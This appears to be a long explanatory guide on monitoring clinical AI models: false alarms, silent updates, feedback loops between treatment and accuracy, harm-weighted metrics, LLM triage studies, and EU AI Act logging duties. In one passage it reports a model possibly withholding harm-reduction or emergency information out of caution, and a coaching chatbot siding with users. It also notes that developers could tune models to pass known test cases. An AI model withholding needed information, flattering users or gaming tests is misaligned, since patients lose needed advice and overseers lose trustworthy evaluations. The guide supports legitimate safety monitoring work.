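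The second example is Epic's model for missed appointments at Mount Sinai in New York. Its AUROC was a modest 0.646 on ordinary days and fell by up to 0.084, to about 0.56, during severe weather. The share of patients who missed their appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points. The model's 22 inputs describe the appointment and the patient's history, so an input test would probably not have detected anything unusual on the day of a flood.

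The true outcomes are easy to get here, because the clinic knows by evening which patients came. But a monthly average could have hidden a drop in accuracy during a two-day storm. The researchers found the drop by linking the log to the National Weather Service's archive and comparing days with and without storms. The drop of 0.084 was the largest among several kinds of weather, so the typical drop was smaller.

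### Many subgroups and few patients

A hospital that wants to protect every group of patients will run many charts, and each one adds false alarms. The scribe's CUSUM had a false alarm about once every two and a half years, so fifty charts like it would produce one about every three weeks. If a hospital runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Luis and colleagues set each of their charts to a false alarm rate of about 5%. They ran separate charts for every finding, for both products and for both directions of change, and did not correct for the number of charts. They accept that some of their four signals may be due to chance.

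The standard way to limit false alarms across many tests is to make each test stricter. With 20 tests, a 0.25% chance of a false alarm in each keeps the overall chance below 5%. However, stricter tests take longer to detect real changes, especially in small groups. It is better to choose a few subgroups in advance, based on where the model is likely to fail, and to treat alarms from any others as tentative until they are checked on new data.

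Checking only overall figures can also miss large errors in small groups. The New York model predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so this error could not have shown up in any overall figure.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) conclude in *KAISEN* that a threshold tuned on one set of patients does not transfer to another. They tested a CUSUM designed to detect growing gaps in error rates between groups, using synthetic patients and 16 diseases. At the main threshold, it gave 27 false alarms and missed 8 real changes. Whether it gave a false alarm or missed a change depended much more on the random set of patients than on the disease. The data were synthetic, but the Bern alarm looks like a real case of the same problem.

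Roy and colleagues also explain that small groups are difficult to test because sensitivity depends only on patients who have the condition. A group of 500 patients with 10 cases of sepsis provides just 10 observations. If a test finds no gap, the model may be fair, or the group may be too small for the test to detect one.

Small hospitals have this problem with all their patients. Suppose doctors at a small hospital check 20 of the scribe's drafts a week instead of 200, so each error is 5% of the sample. If the true error rate is 5%, they will find three or more errors in about 8% of weeks, which is enough to set off the alarm in the worked example. The hospital would get a false alarm at least once every three months on average. The usual wider settings would reduce the false alarms, but the hospital would then need about three months to detect a rise from 5% to 9%, compared with two or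 three weeks for the larger hospital on the same settings.

Label-free tests need large samples too. In the Ontario experiment, Kore and colleagues increased the share of male patients and looked for the change in samples of different sizes. The test never detected it with 500 images, but detected an increase of 40% with 4,000. A clinic that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect that many.

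Small hospitals can pool their results. Luis and colleagues built a system in which each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary figures, so patient data stays on site. Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same version of the model. If each has tuned it locally, as with Epic's second sepsis model, a fault at one hospital may not show in the average.

### Catching a silent update

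When a vendor changes a model without telling the hospital, live monitoring may show a change but not its cause. The patients, the laboratory and the model could all have changed in the same month. The hospital can check for changes in the model or its software by running a fixed set of test cases through the model every night or every week. The inputs never change, so any real change in the outputs must come from the model or the software around it.

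If a conventional risk score gives a different number for the same inputs, it has changed. Detecting a change in a language model takes a statistical test, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. In San Diego, pairs of answers from the same model to the same question matched 95.4% of the time. At that rate, two runs of an unchanged model on 200 questions would differ on about nine answers and rarely on more than 18. If 30 answers changed overnight, the hospital should ask the vendor why.

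A jump in the test results with no new version number in the event log suggests an unannounced update. The hospital should label test runs in the log so that they aren't counted as real patients.

Some of the test cases need to be close to the alert threshold, since a small change in the model will show up there first. All of them should have known correct answers, so the hospital can tell whether an update made the model better or worse. The hospital should keep the cases private, because a developer who had them could tune the model to pass.

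If an update changes one output in 1,000, a fixed test set of 200 cases has only an 18% chance of including an affected case. The set also can't reveal a new laboratory kit or a sicker population, because its cases never change, so the hospital needs live monitoring as well. With a finished product, the hospital may only be able to submit test cases by creating fictional patients in its record system. This is more work, but it tests the whole route from the record to the alert.

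## Does a fall in accuracy show that patients are being harmed?

An accuracy alarm means that more outputs have been wrong than the hospital expected. It does not show whether any patients were harmed, because either accuracy or harm can change without the other.

| Accuracy | Harm | Example | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | After an update, the insulin assistant leaves kidney disease out of its searches, and some doctors give the doubled doses | Goes off, rightly |
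| Falls | Does not rise | Doctors treat every patient whom a septic shock model flags, and the predicted shock never comes | Goes off although patients are doing better |
| Holds | Rises | Doctors withhold a treatment from patients with poor predicted survival, who then die as predicted | Stays silent when it is needed |
| Holds | Does not rise | Clalit's laboratories change a blood test kit, and most predictions hardly move | Stays silent, rightly |

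Only the last example is a real event, but the second and third have close counterparts in medicine.

### Counting errors by the harm they do

Plain accuracy is the share of outputs that are right, so a missed patient and a false alarm each count as one error. Suppose a deterioration alert scores 10,000 patients, of whom 500 deteriorate. It misses 200 of them and gives 1,700 false alarms, so 1,900 outputs are wrong and accuracy is 81%. The next year it again scores 10,000 patients, but misses 240 who deteriorate and gives 1,660 false alarms, perhaps because someone raised the threshold. Accuracy is still 81%, although 40 more patients deteriorated without a warning.

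A better measure for patients is expected harm, added up over every type of error:

Expected harm = sum of (how often the error occurs × chance that someone acts on it × severity if they do)

Staff "act on" a miss by leaving the patient alone because no page came. Suppose nurses notice half of the missed patients anyway, and each of the others spends four extra days in hospital. Suppose also that staff act on 30% of false alarms, and that the unneeded tests add a tenth of a day to each of those patients' stays.

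| | Harm from misses | Harm from false alarms | Total extra days | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 × 0.5 × 4 = 400 | 1,700 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 51 | 451 | 81% |
| Second year | 240 × 0.5 × 4 = 480 | 1,660 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 50 | 530 | 81% |

Expected harm has risen by about 17%. Sensitivity fell from 60% to 52%, which would have revealed the change but not how much it increased expected harm.

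An error log can supply the first term, how often each error occurs, if the hospital can find the misses. It can also supply part of the second. The pharmacists who reviewed prescription warnings accepted 5 of the 15 false ones, so the chance of acting on a false warning was about a third. In Ho Chi Minh City, the software recorded whether clinicians had handled or ignored each tetanus alert. Noori and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients. This may have been alert fatigue, or the staff may already have known that those patients were in danger. The log shows that nobody responded to an alert, but this does the patient no harm if a nurse is already at the bedside.

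Severity is the hardest term to get from a log. The outcomes field can show that a patient went to intensive care, but not whether she would have gone there if the score had been right. People have to estimate that, or compare similar patients treated with and without the model.

The formula adds up harm from errors only, so it also misses the harm that a correct prediction can cause by leading doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

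### How treatment changes apparent accuracy

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. When it flags a patient, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure stays up and the prediction looks wrong, so the model appears less accurate as treatment improves.

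The opposite can happen when doctors reserve a treatment for patients who are likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients in the last stage of cancer. A hospital wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only those with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the people who benefited from it.

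The table puts invented numbers on both examples, with 100 patients in each risk group.

| | Sepsis model | Radiotherapy model |
|---|---|---|
| Who got the treatment before | Nobody | Everybody |
| Who gets it now | High-risk patients | Patients with slow-growing tumours |
| Outcomes before | Low blood pressure in 40 high-risk and 10 low-risk patients | 40 with fast-growing and 60 with slow-growing tumours survive |
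| Outcomes now | Low blood pressure in 20 high-risk and 10 low-risk patients | 20 with fast-growing and 60 with slow-growing tumours survive |
| Effect on patients | 20 fewer episodes | 20 more deaths |
| AUROC | Falls from 0.70 to 0.60 | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 |

A hospital that judged the two models by AUROC would withdraw the one that helps patients and keep the one that causes extra deaths. The error log would not reveal the harm in the radiotherapy case either, because each extra death counts as a correct prediction.

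van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting. The model sorts patients into two groups, and before it arrived either everybody or nobody got the treatment.

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
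| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The same change in AUROC can therefore indicate harm or benefit, depending on what doctors did before. When the researchers simulated many versions of this setting, AUROC rose for some harmful models even with ordinary treatment effects, sometimes by more than 0.1.

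They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the change in treatment has no effect. In the sepsis example, the model predicted a 40% risk for the high-risk group, and treatment cut the actual rate to 20%. If the rate had stayed at 40%, the prediction would have stayed accurate, but the alerts would have achieved nothing.

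The direction of the error is therefore worth monitoring. The sepsis patients did better than predicted, and the patients with fast-growing tumours did worse. The direction is more informative than AUROC, but it still compares present outcomes with past ones, so a milder flu season or a new antibiotic would also make patients do better than predicted.

These proofs assume that the mix of patients stays the same, so they don't cover the drift that hospitals most want to detect. Hospitals also rarely treat everybody or nobody. Few could therefore find their own case in the table, and it is best used as a reason to doubt a simple reading of AUROC.

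*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to clinical AI for practising doctors, describes the well-known poor performance of the first version of Epic's sepsis model at a large academic hospital. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and produced alerts on 18% of admissions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that low AUROCs like this one could partly reflect successful treatment. That explanation works only if doctors were acting on the model's scores, which an event log could have shown.

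### Predictions that nobody can check

Some self-fulfilling predictions leave no evidence of whether they were right. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. The tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support. This may well be the right decision. But if the prognosis was mistaken, nobody will find out, because he dies after life support is withdrawn whether or not it was correct.

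Retraining can make matters worse. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the developer retrains the model on these deaths, the prediction falls to 0%. By then ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the data can't show it. A hospital that retrains automatically after every alarm could build this kind of mistake into its model.

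### Proposed corrections

The most reliable correction is a randomised trial. A cluster trial gives the model to randomly chosen wards or hospitals and compares their patients' outcomes with those in the others. The trial counts deaths and injuries, so it doesn't matter if treatment changes the accuracy figures. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites one such trial, of an early warning system called CONCERN, which cut deaths by 35.6% and time in hospital by 11.2%. But trials are slow and expensive, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time one ends. A trial of one version in one group of hospitals also can't show that the model is still safe three years later.

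A second approach is to correct the monitoring for treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapts the CUSUM chart to follow accuracy among comparable patients. This requires assuming either that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded facts would have had the same risk without treatment, or that any bias in whom doctors treat stays constant over time. The first assumption fails if doctors treat a patient because he looks grey and nobody writes that down. The second fails if doctors come to trust the model more. The paper also examines how too much trust can delay detection of a fall in accuracy. If doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain to test it on.

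Developers can also build models that predict a patient's outcome with and without the treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this for intensive care, because a doctor could then see that ECMO might help a patient whose outlook is poor. Ideally, developers train such models on data from randomised trials. Models trained on ordinary records rely on the same assumption about unrecorded reasons for treatment.

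A more modest step is to test whether the predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents an algorithm that intervenes on a set number of cases and then gives a yes-or-no answer. If the answer were yes, a hospital would have reason to distrust its accuracy charts, but it still wouldn't know whether patients were better or worse off. It would also have to repeat the test as practice changed.

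Without an experiment, a hospital can often calculate only an upper limit on the benefit of acting on a model's predictions. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) concludes that evaluations using past data either need strong assumptions or give only the best possible case. For example, if an alert fires for 300 of 500 patients who deteriorate, acting on it can prevent at most 300 deteriorations. It could also prevent fewer or none, or even increase the total if the treatment does harm.

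### Three devices out of 1,357

Few developers have measured patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues checked every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 had a linked trial on the American register ClinicalTrials.gov, and 12 had posted results there. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health. In three it was a process such as workflow, and in three it was a patient outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

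The count probably misses some evidence. It relied on trial numbers in the FDA's own summaries and on automated searches of published papers, so it could have missed trials that started after clearance or appeared only on a European register. It also excluded trials that recorded deaths as a secondary measure. But *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier review that used different methods, also found very little evidence. It examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found a randomised trial reported for six.

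When a model's accuracy falls, a hospital usually can't look up how much benefit the model was providing before. If it was providing none, the fall may not matter much.

### Failures that averages hid

The MedLog pilots show how a model can fail a particular group of patients while its overall accuracy looks acceptable. In Bern, BEACON's predicted risk for patients whose circulation was about to fail fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their laboratory results became outdated. The comparison drew on 8,718 records from 72 patients, so this was not an isolated case.

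The fault is dangerous because, as Noori and colleagues warn, clinicians may take a falling score as a sign of recovery when the data are merely old. The fault may even have improved BEACON's average accuracy. Doctors order more tests for patients they worry about, so a model that treats a recent test as a warning sign will often be right. But it will be wrong about the patients who most need an alert, those nobody is worried about.

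The fault could also make itself worse. Doctors in Bern ordered more lactate tests after an alarm. If the alarms prompted the tests, a patient with a low score would get fewer tests, so her results would get older and her score would fall further. The pilot can't show whether this happened.

BEACON's performance also varied with age. Its AUROC for respiratory failure was 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those aged 65 or over. The median age in the unit was 68, so the older group presumably made up a large share of its patients.

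In New York, patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, but Epic's model had predicted 31.7%. At other times of day, the model overestimated the rate of missed appointments by 5 to 13 percentage points. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening visits and 5.9% of visits at other times, so the model's training data probably came from a different population.

The 2,122 evening records were 0.07% of the total, so the error moves the overall average by only 0.02 points, but there were still about 570 more missed visits than predicted. Whether anyone was harmed depends on how the clinics used the predictions. If staff phoned only the patients with high scores, some of these women may have gone without a reminder, but the pilot didn't track their health.

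### Harmful behaviour in models that give advice

Harmful behaviour is an output, or a pattern of outputs and reliance on them, that raises patients' risk of injury, whether or not average accuracy changes. The term is most useful for language models, because a reply can leave a patient in danger even if every sentence in it is true.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, gives a clear example of over-reassurance. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, asking how urgently the patient needed care. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In an asthma case, it identified that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood but treated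 this as less serious because he could still speak in full sentences.

The 52% failure rate comes from only two conditions, severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 failures involved asthma. In another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and other textbook emergencies, the tool never recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It seems to have trouble when recognising an emergency depends on how the patient's condition is changing.

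The same experiment shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to patient harm. When the researchers added test results and vital signs to the cases, overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, but almost all of that gain could have come from patients who were not in danger. In emergencies, the share of responses that understated the urgency went from 47% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance.

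Newer models did better, though on different questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of these models on high-risk breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These rates are rough because each is based on 50 responses.

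A reply can recommend the right level of urgency and still be inadequate because it leaves out something it should contain. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT's advice on urgency was acceptable in 80% of responses, but only 12 of its 30 responses to a crisis contained everything they should have. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner was also inconsistent. When a patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of his case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, even though normal blood tests have no bearing on whether he is about to kill himself.

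Tests on written cases may also miss what happens in real use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) collected conversations donated by users in four Global South countries. The model used information about a person to adjust its tone, but it didn't add warnings or refer people to a doctor more often. According to the paper, progress on safety benchmarks did not carry over to these conversations. However, its safety scores came from an LLM judge, and the newest model had only 30 to 282 conversations per country.

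Bad advice does not always lead to injury. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools underestimated the urgency of 2% to 17.2% of cases, but no study reported a resulting serious injury. Patients may have ignored the advice, or had time to seek help when they got worse. The studies may also have been too small to detect rare injuries. In one study, the tool underestimated the urgency in 14 of 126 assessments. None of the 14 involved life-threatening symptoms, but zero in 126 is compatible with a true rate of such errors of up to about 2.4%.

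### Omissions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of potential harm. It uses 100 cases based on real questions that general doctors asked specialists, with ten variants of each case. The models' advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a vital test.

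The team also scored a plan of doing nothing, which carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better. For a clinic with no specialist, a model that makes serious omissions may still be safer than no advice. A hospital should consider what will replace a flawed model before switching it off.

These are rates of potential harm. They assume that a doctor follows the model's plan as if it were complete, so the harm formula sets the chance that the doctor acts on it to 100%. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it. Many omissions were of counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have provided without being told.

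Averages can also hide omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what six models left out, on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 4 on one question about harm reduction (making a risky practice such as drug use less dangerous), where four of the other models scored 1, but it scored 0 on several emergencies. It may be leaving out information to be cautious, which would protect the developer from some complaints but expose patients to the risks of missing information.

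### Over-reliance by staff

Harm can also rise when the model stays the same but staff check it less. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to criticise AI output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half, after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

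Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

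Both experiments probably exaggerate the problem in everyday practice. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a tool that a hospital would keep, and no patient was at risk. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, including a check for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly tell notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This suggests that doctors did little copying overall, but it doesn't show what they do when the chatbot is wrong.

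A hospital can measure over-reliance by tracking the share of wrong outputs that staff accept, provided its error log records what staff did with each one. If that share rises from 20% to 40% while the error rate stays the same, expected harm doubles, but a chart of accuracy would not show the change.

Some evidence suggests that warnings help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Like other monitors that rely on agreement, the light can wrongly show green if the models share a mistake.

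### Detectors built for harm

Several kinds of detector look for harm directly, and each has its own blind spot.

| Detector | What it looks for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted review | Errors in a sample of outputs, weighted by the harm they could do | Rare errors outside the sample |
| Never-event rule | An output that should never occur, such as a dose above a fixed limit | Any danger for which nobody wrote a rule |
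| Targeted classifier | One kind of danger in every output, such as signs of suicide risk | Indirect or coded language |
| Subgroup check | A group of patients for whom the model does worse | Groups that are small or that nobody thought of |
| Outcome study | More or fewer deaths and injuries with the model than without | Which outputs caused the difference |

Severity weighting lowers the score of a plan that leaves out a vital step. Suppose a patient needs ten actions and the model suggests nine, omitting the scan that would find a clot. Without weighting, the plan scores 90%. If the scan counts ten times as much as each of the other actions, the plan scores 9 out of 19, or 47%. In NOHARM, three doctors rated each possible action from 1 to 9, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. An automatic grader matched the models' plans to these ratings. Wu and colleagues found that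 the grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other (kappa 0.80 and 0.78). *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) replaces the doctors with a jury of language models that rates seven kinds of harm. This is cheaper, but LLM judges often overlook omissions, and the jury shares this weakness.

Rules for never-events are the simplest detector. The insulin assistant's hospital could block any long-acting dose above 0.15 units per kilogram for a patient with failing kidneys. The limit for the 80 kg man would be 12 units, so the answer of 20 would never have reached the doctor. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024) applied this idea to invented drug names in reports of side effects. Its rules didn't cover other never-events, such as misreading whether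 a side effect came back when the patient took the drug again.

Some systems check every reply before the patient sees it. *CareGuardAI* (2026) rates each draft for risk, has the model rewrite it if the risk is too high, and passes the case on if rewriting doesn't help. On a benchmark of 466 prompts, unsafe replies fell from 19.7% to 2.8%. But the benchmark counts giving a diagnosis or prescribing a drug as unsafe if the context is missing, so a model can improve its score by saying less. A hospital that installs such a filter should also measure omissions.

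The best evidence on targeted classifiers comes from mental health chatbots. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. A classifier checks Ash's conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. An LLM judge reviewed the conversations and flagged 800, of which the classifier had flagged 456. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The classifier therefore found at most 85% of the risky conversations among the 800, assuming that all 456 it flagged involved a real risk.

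The chatbot itself had given crisis contacts in 77 of the 80 conversations, so only three people got none. One of the three wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone. That conversation must still be logged as a failure of the safety procedure, though it may not have harmed her. Some of the classifier's misses were hard to avoid. For example, one user had devised a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts.

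The judge could also have missed cases, so clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random. They found a risk in six, and in each case the judge had flagged it and the chatbot had handled it. With only six cases, however, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The failure rate could also be as high as 0.5%, or 100 failures in 20,000 conversations, even though clinicians found none in the 600.

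Classifiers can also be too sensitive. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that the American company Grow Therapy offers between therapy sessions. A second model reads every message, and if it detects serious danger, it pauses the conversation and alerts the therapist. Clinicians who reviewed the logs found that this second model was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services. They also noticed that the coach tended to take the client's side in quarrels. No accuracy score would have revealed this tendency, because there is no ground truth for how to answer someone who is angry with a friend.

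The company has had over 350,000 conversations, far too many to read. Scult and colleagues argue that reading them all would be unsafe anyway, because people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. Instead, a model scores every conversation, and clinicians read the safety alerts, a larger share of the low-scoring and very long conversations, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample lets them discover problems that the scoring model wasn't built to find.

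### Are accuracy alarms worth having?

Accuracy is worth tracking mainly because it is easy to measure. Hospitals already hold many of the diagnoses and outcomes they need, and software can count the errors every night. A broken input or a bad update will often lower accuracy before anyone has linked it to an injury. An outcome study would take years to find the same fault, and deaths are too rare and have too many causes to be a useful weekly measure.

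The argument against accuracy charts is that steady results can stop people from looking for problems. Neither BEACON's stale results nor New York's evening clinics would have set off an alarm based on overall accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize regulators' monitoring plans for concentrating on predictive performance, which would let a self-fulfilling model pass year after year.

How strongly a fall in accuracy suggests harm depends on whether the tool's output can change the outcome it is judged against. A tool that reads brain scans cannot change whether a bleed is present, so a fall in its sensitivity is strong evidence of danger. A fall in the accuracy of a deterioration score is much weaker evidence, because staff who respond well to an alert can prevent the deterioration it predicted, which makes the alert look wrong. For a chatbot, a single accuracy figure is too crude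 to be much use as evidence of either harm or safety.

The alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is not evidence that patients are safe. For a deterioration score, a hospital could add three inexpensive charts: how many patients collapsed without staff being paged first, how often staff treated the patients who were flagged, and how many patients in each risk band died or went to intensive care. If accuracy fell while staff treated flagged patients more often and fewer high-risk patients died, the model might be succeeding. If accuracy fell and more patients collapsed without a page, the hospital would have grounds to suspend the score that day, even before it knew the cause.

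## What logging and monitoring does the law require of each party?

From August 2028, European Union law is due to require hospitals to suspend the use of a dangerous score. The same law will require developers to build automatic event logs into their products, and both developers and hospitals will have to keep the logs. The United States has no general rule that AI devices must log each use. England requires developers and hospitals to list the ways software could hurt patients, but this list does not record what the software did.

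### Event logs in the EU AI Act

The logging rules apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess that device before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment, so a deterioration alert or an image reader will normally be high-risk.

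Article 12 is about what the product can do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which reproduces the law, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to one of these purposes:

- spotting situations in which the system may put people at risk, or in which it has changed substantially since its assessment
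- helping the developer to monitor the product after sale
- helping the deployer to monitor it in use

The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as identifying people in a crowd by their faces. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For a clinical model, the developer has to work out which events are relevant, perhaps with help from the new ISO standard on logging.

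A developer would struggle to defend a log that records only alerts, like the one in Ho Chi Minh City, as a way of spotting risk. But Article 12 does not expressly require an entry for every score, and it does not require the log to include outcomes or staff feedback. A developer could probably comply and still leave the hospital unable to tell from the log which scores were wrong.

aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects the purposes to familiar tools. It recommends a log of every prediction to find the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, and treats drift detection as one way to carry out the developer's monitoring.

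*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, a full record of inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough to comply with Article 12. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who was supposed to check the model or take over from it. This is a broad reading of Article 12, which covers the system's own events. Still, a hospital has good reason to log who saw an alert and what they did, because otherwise it can't tell a missed warning from an ignored one.

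### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Developers (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*) and deployers (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*) must each keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

The hospital would normally control the logs if the model runs on its own servers, as BEACON does in Bern, while the vendor probably controls them if it runs the model in the cloud. Neither article requires either party to share its logs with the other, so a hospital that wants to investigate a vendor's product needs a right of access in its contract.

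Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the woman with pneumonia, whose final diagnosis came on day 19, but it is too short for a cancer that an image-reading tool missed. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose should mean several years for such a tool, but the Act leaves the developer and the hospital to decide that.

### The deployer's duty to monitor

Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The developer writes those instructions, so it has a lot of influence over how much work the hospital must do. Instructions that require the hospital to compare scores with transfers to intensive care every month create a much larger duty than instructions that require only reports of malfunctions. Article 13 requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret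 the logs, but it doesn't prescribe a method for finding errors.

The hospital must also ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A switch to a different blood test kit, as happened at Clalit, could therefore raise a compliance question for the hospital as well as the developer.

If a hospital has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the developer or distributor and the national authority that polices products on the market. "Risk" here legally means a danger to health or safety beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A single CUSUM alarm would rarely be enough to show this, but an alarm together with several patients who collapsed without a page might well be.

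The duty to suspend has no express exception for a flawed model that is still safer than no model. A clinic without specialists might have to choose between the two. To keep using the model, it would have to argue that the remaining danger was acceptable given the model's purpose, and it would need good records to support that argument.

### The developer's monitoring plan

The developer has a wider duty, because it can compare many customers. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires it to have a monitoring system based on a written plan, which forms part of the product's technical documentation. The developer must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's life and check whether the product still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also study how the product interacts with other AI systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital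 155*, this monitoring is meant to let developers learn from experience and correct problems in time.

Much of the data that the developer needs belongs to hospitals. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform the developer "where relevant". Neither provision clearly obliges a hospital to send the later diagnoses that would show which outputs were wrong, so a developer with an excellent monitoring plan could still lack them.

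The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a template. The template was originally going to be binding, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) made it voluntary so that developers can fit the plan to their own organisation. A device maker can add the AI elements to the monitoring plan it already has under device law, provided the level of protection is equivalent.

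### August 2028, with exceptions

The same regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The stated reason is delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The articles will apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to a separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III. That list includes systems for sorting emergency patients by urgency, so the developer of such a tool needs to establish which date applies.

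The postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, as the law firm White & Case points out in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 72 is in another chapter, so its duty to have a monitoring plan has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that make a device's AI high-risk are in Chapter III, so Article 72 seems not to apply to any medical devices until 2028.

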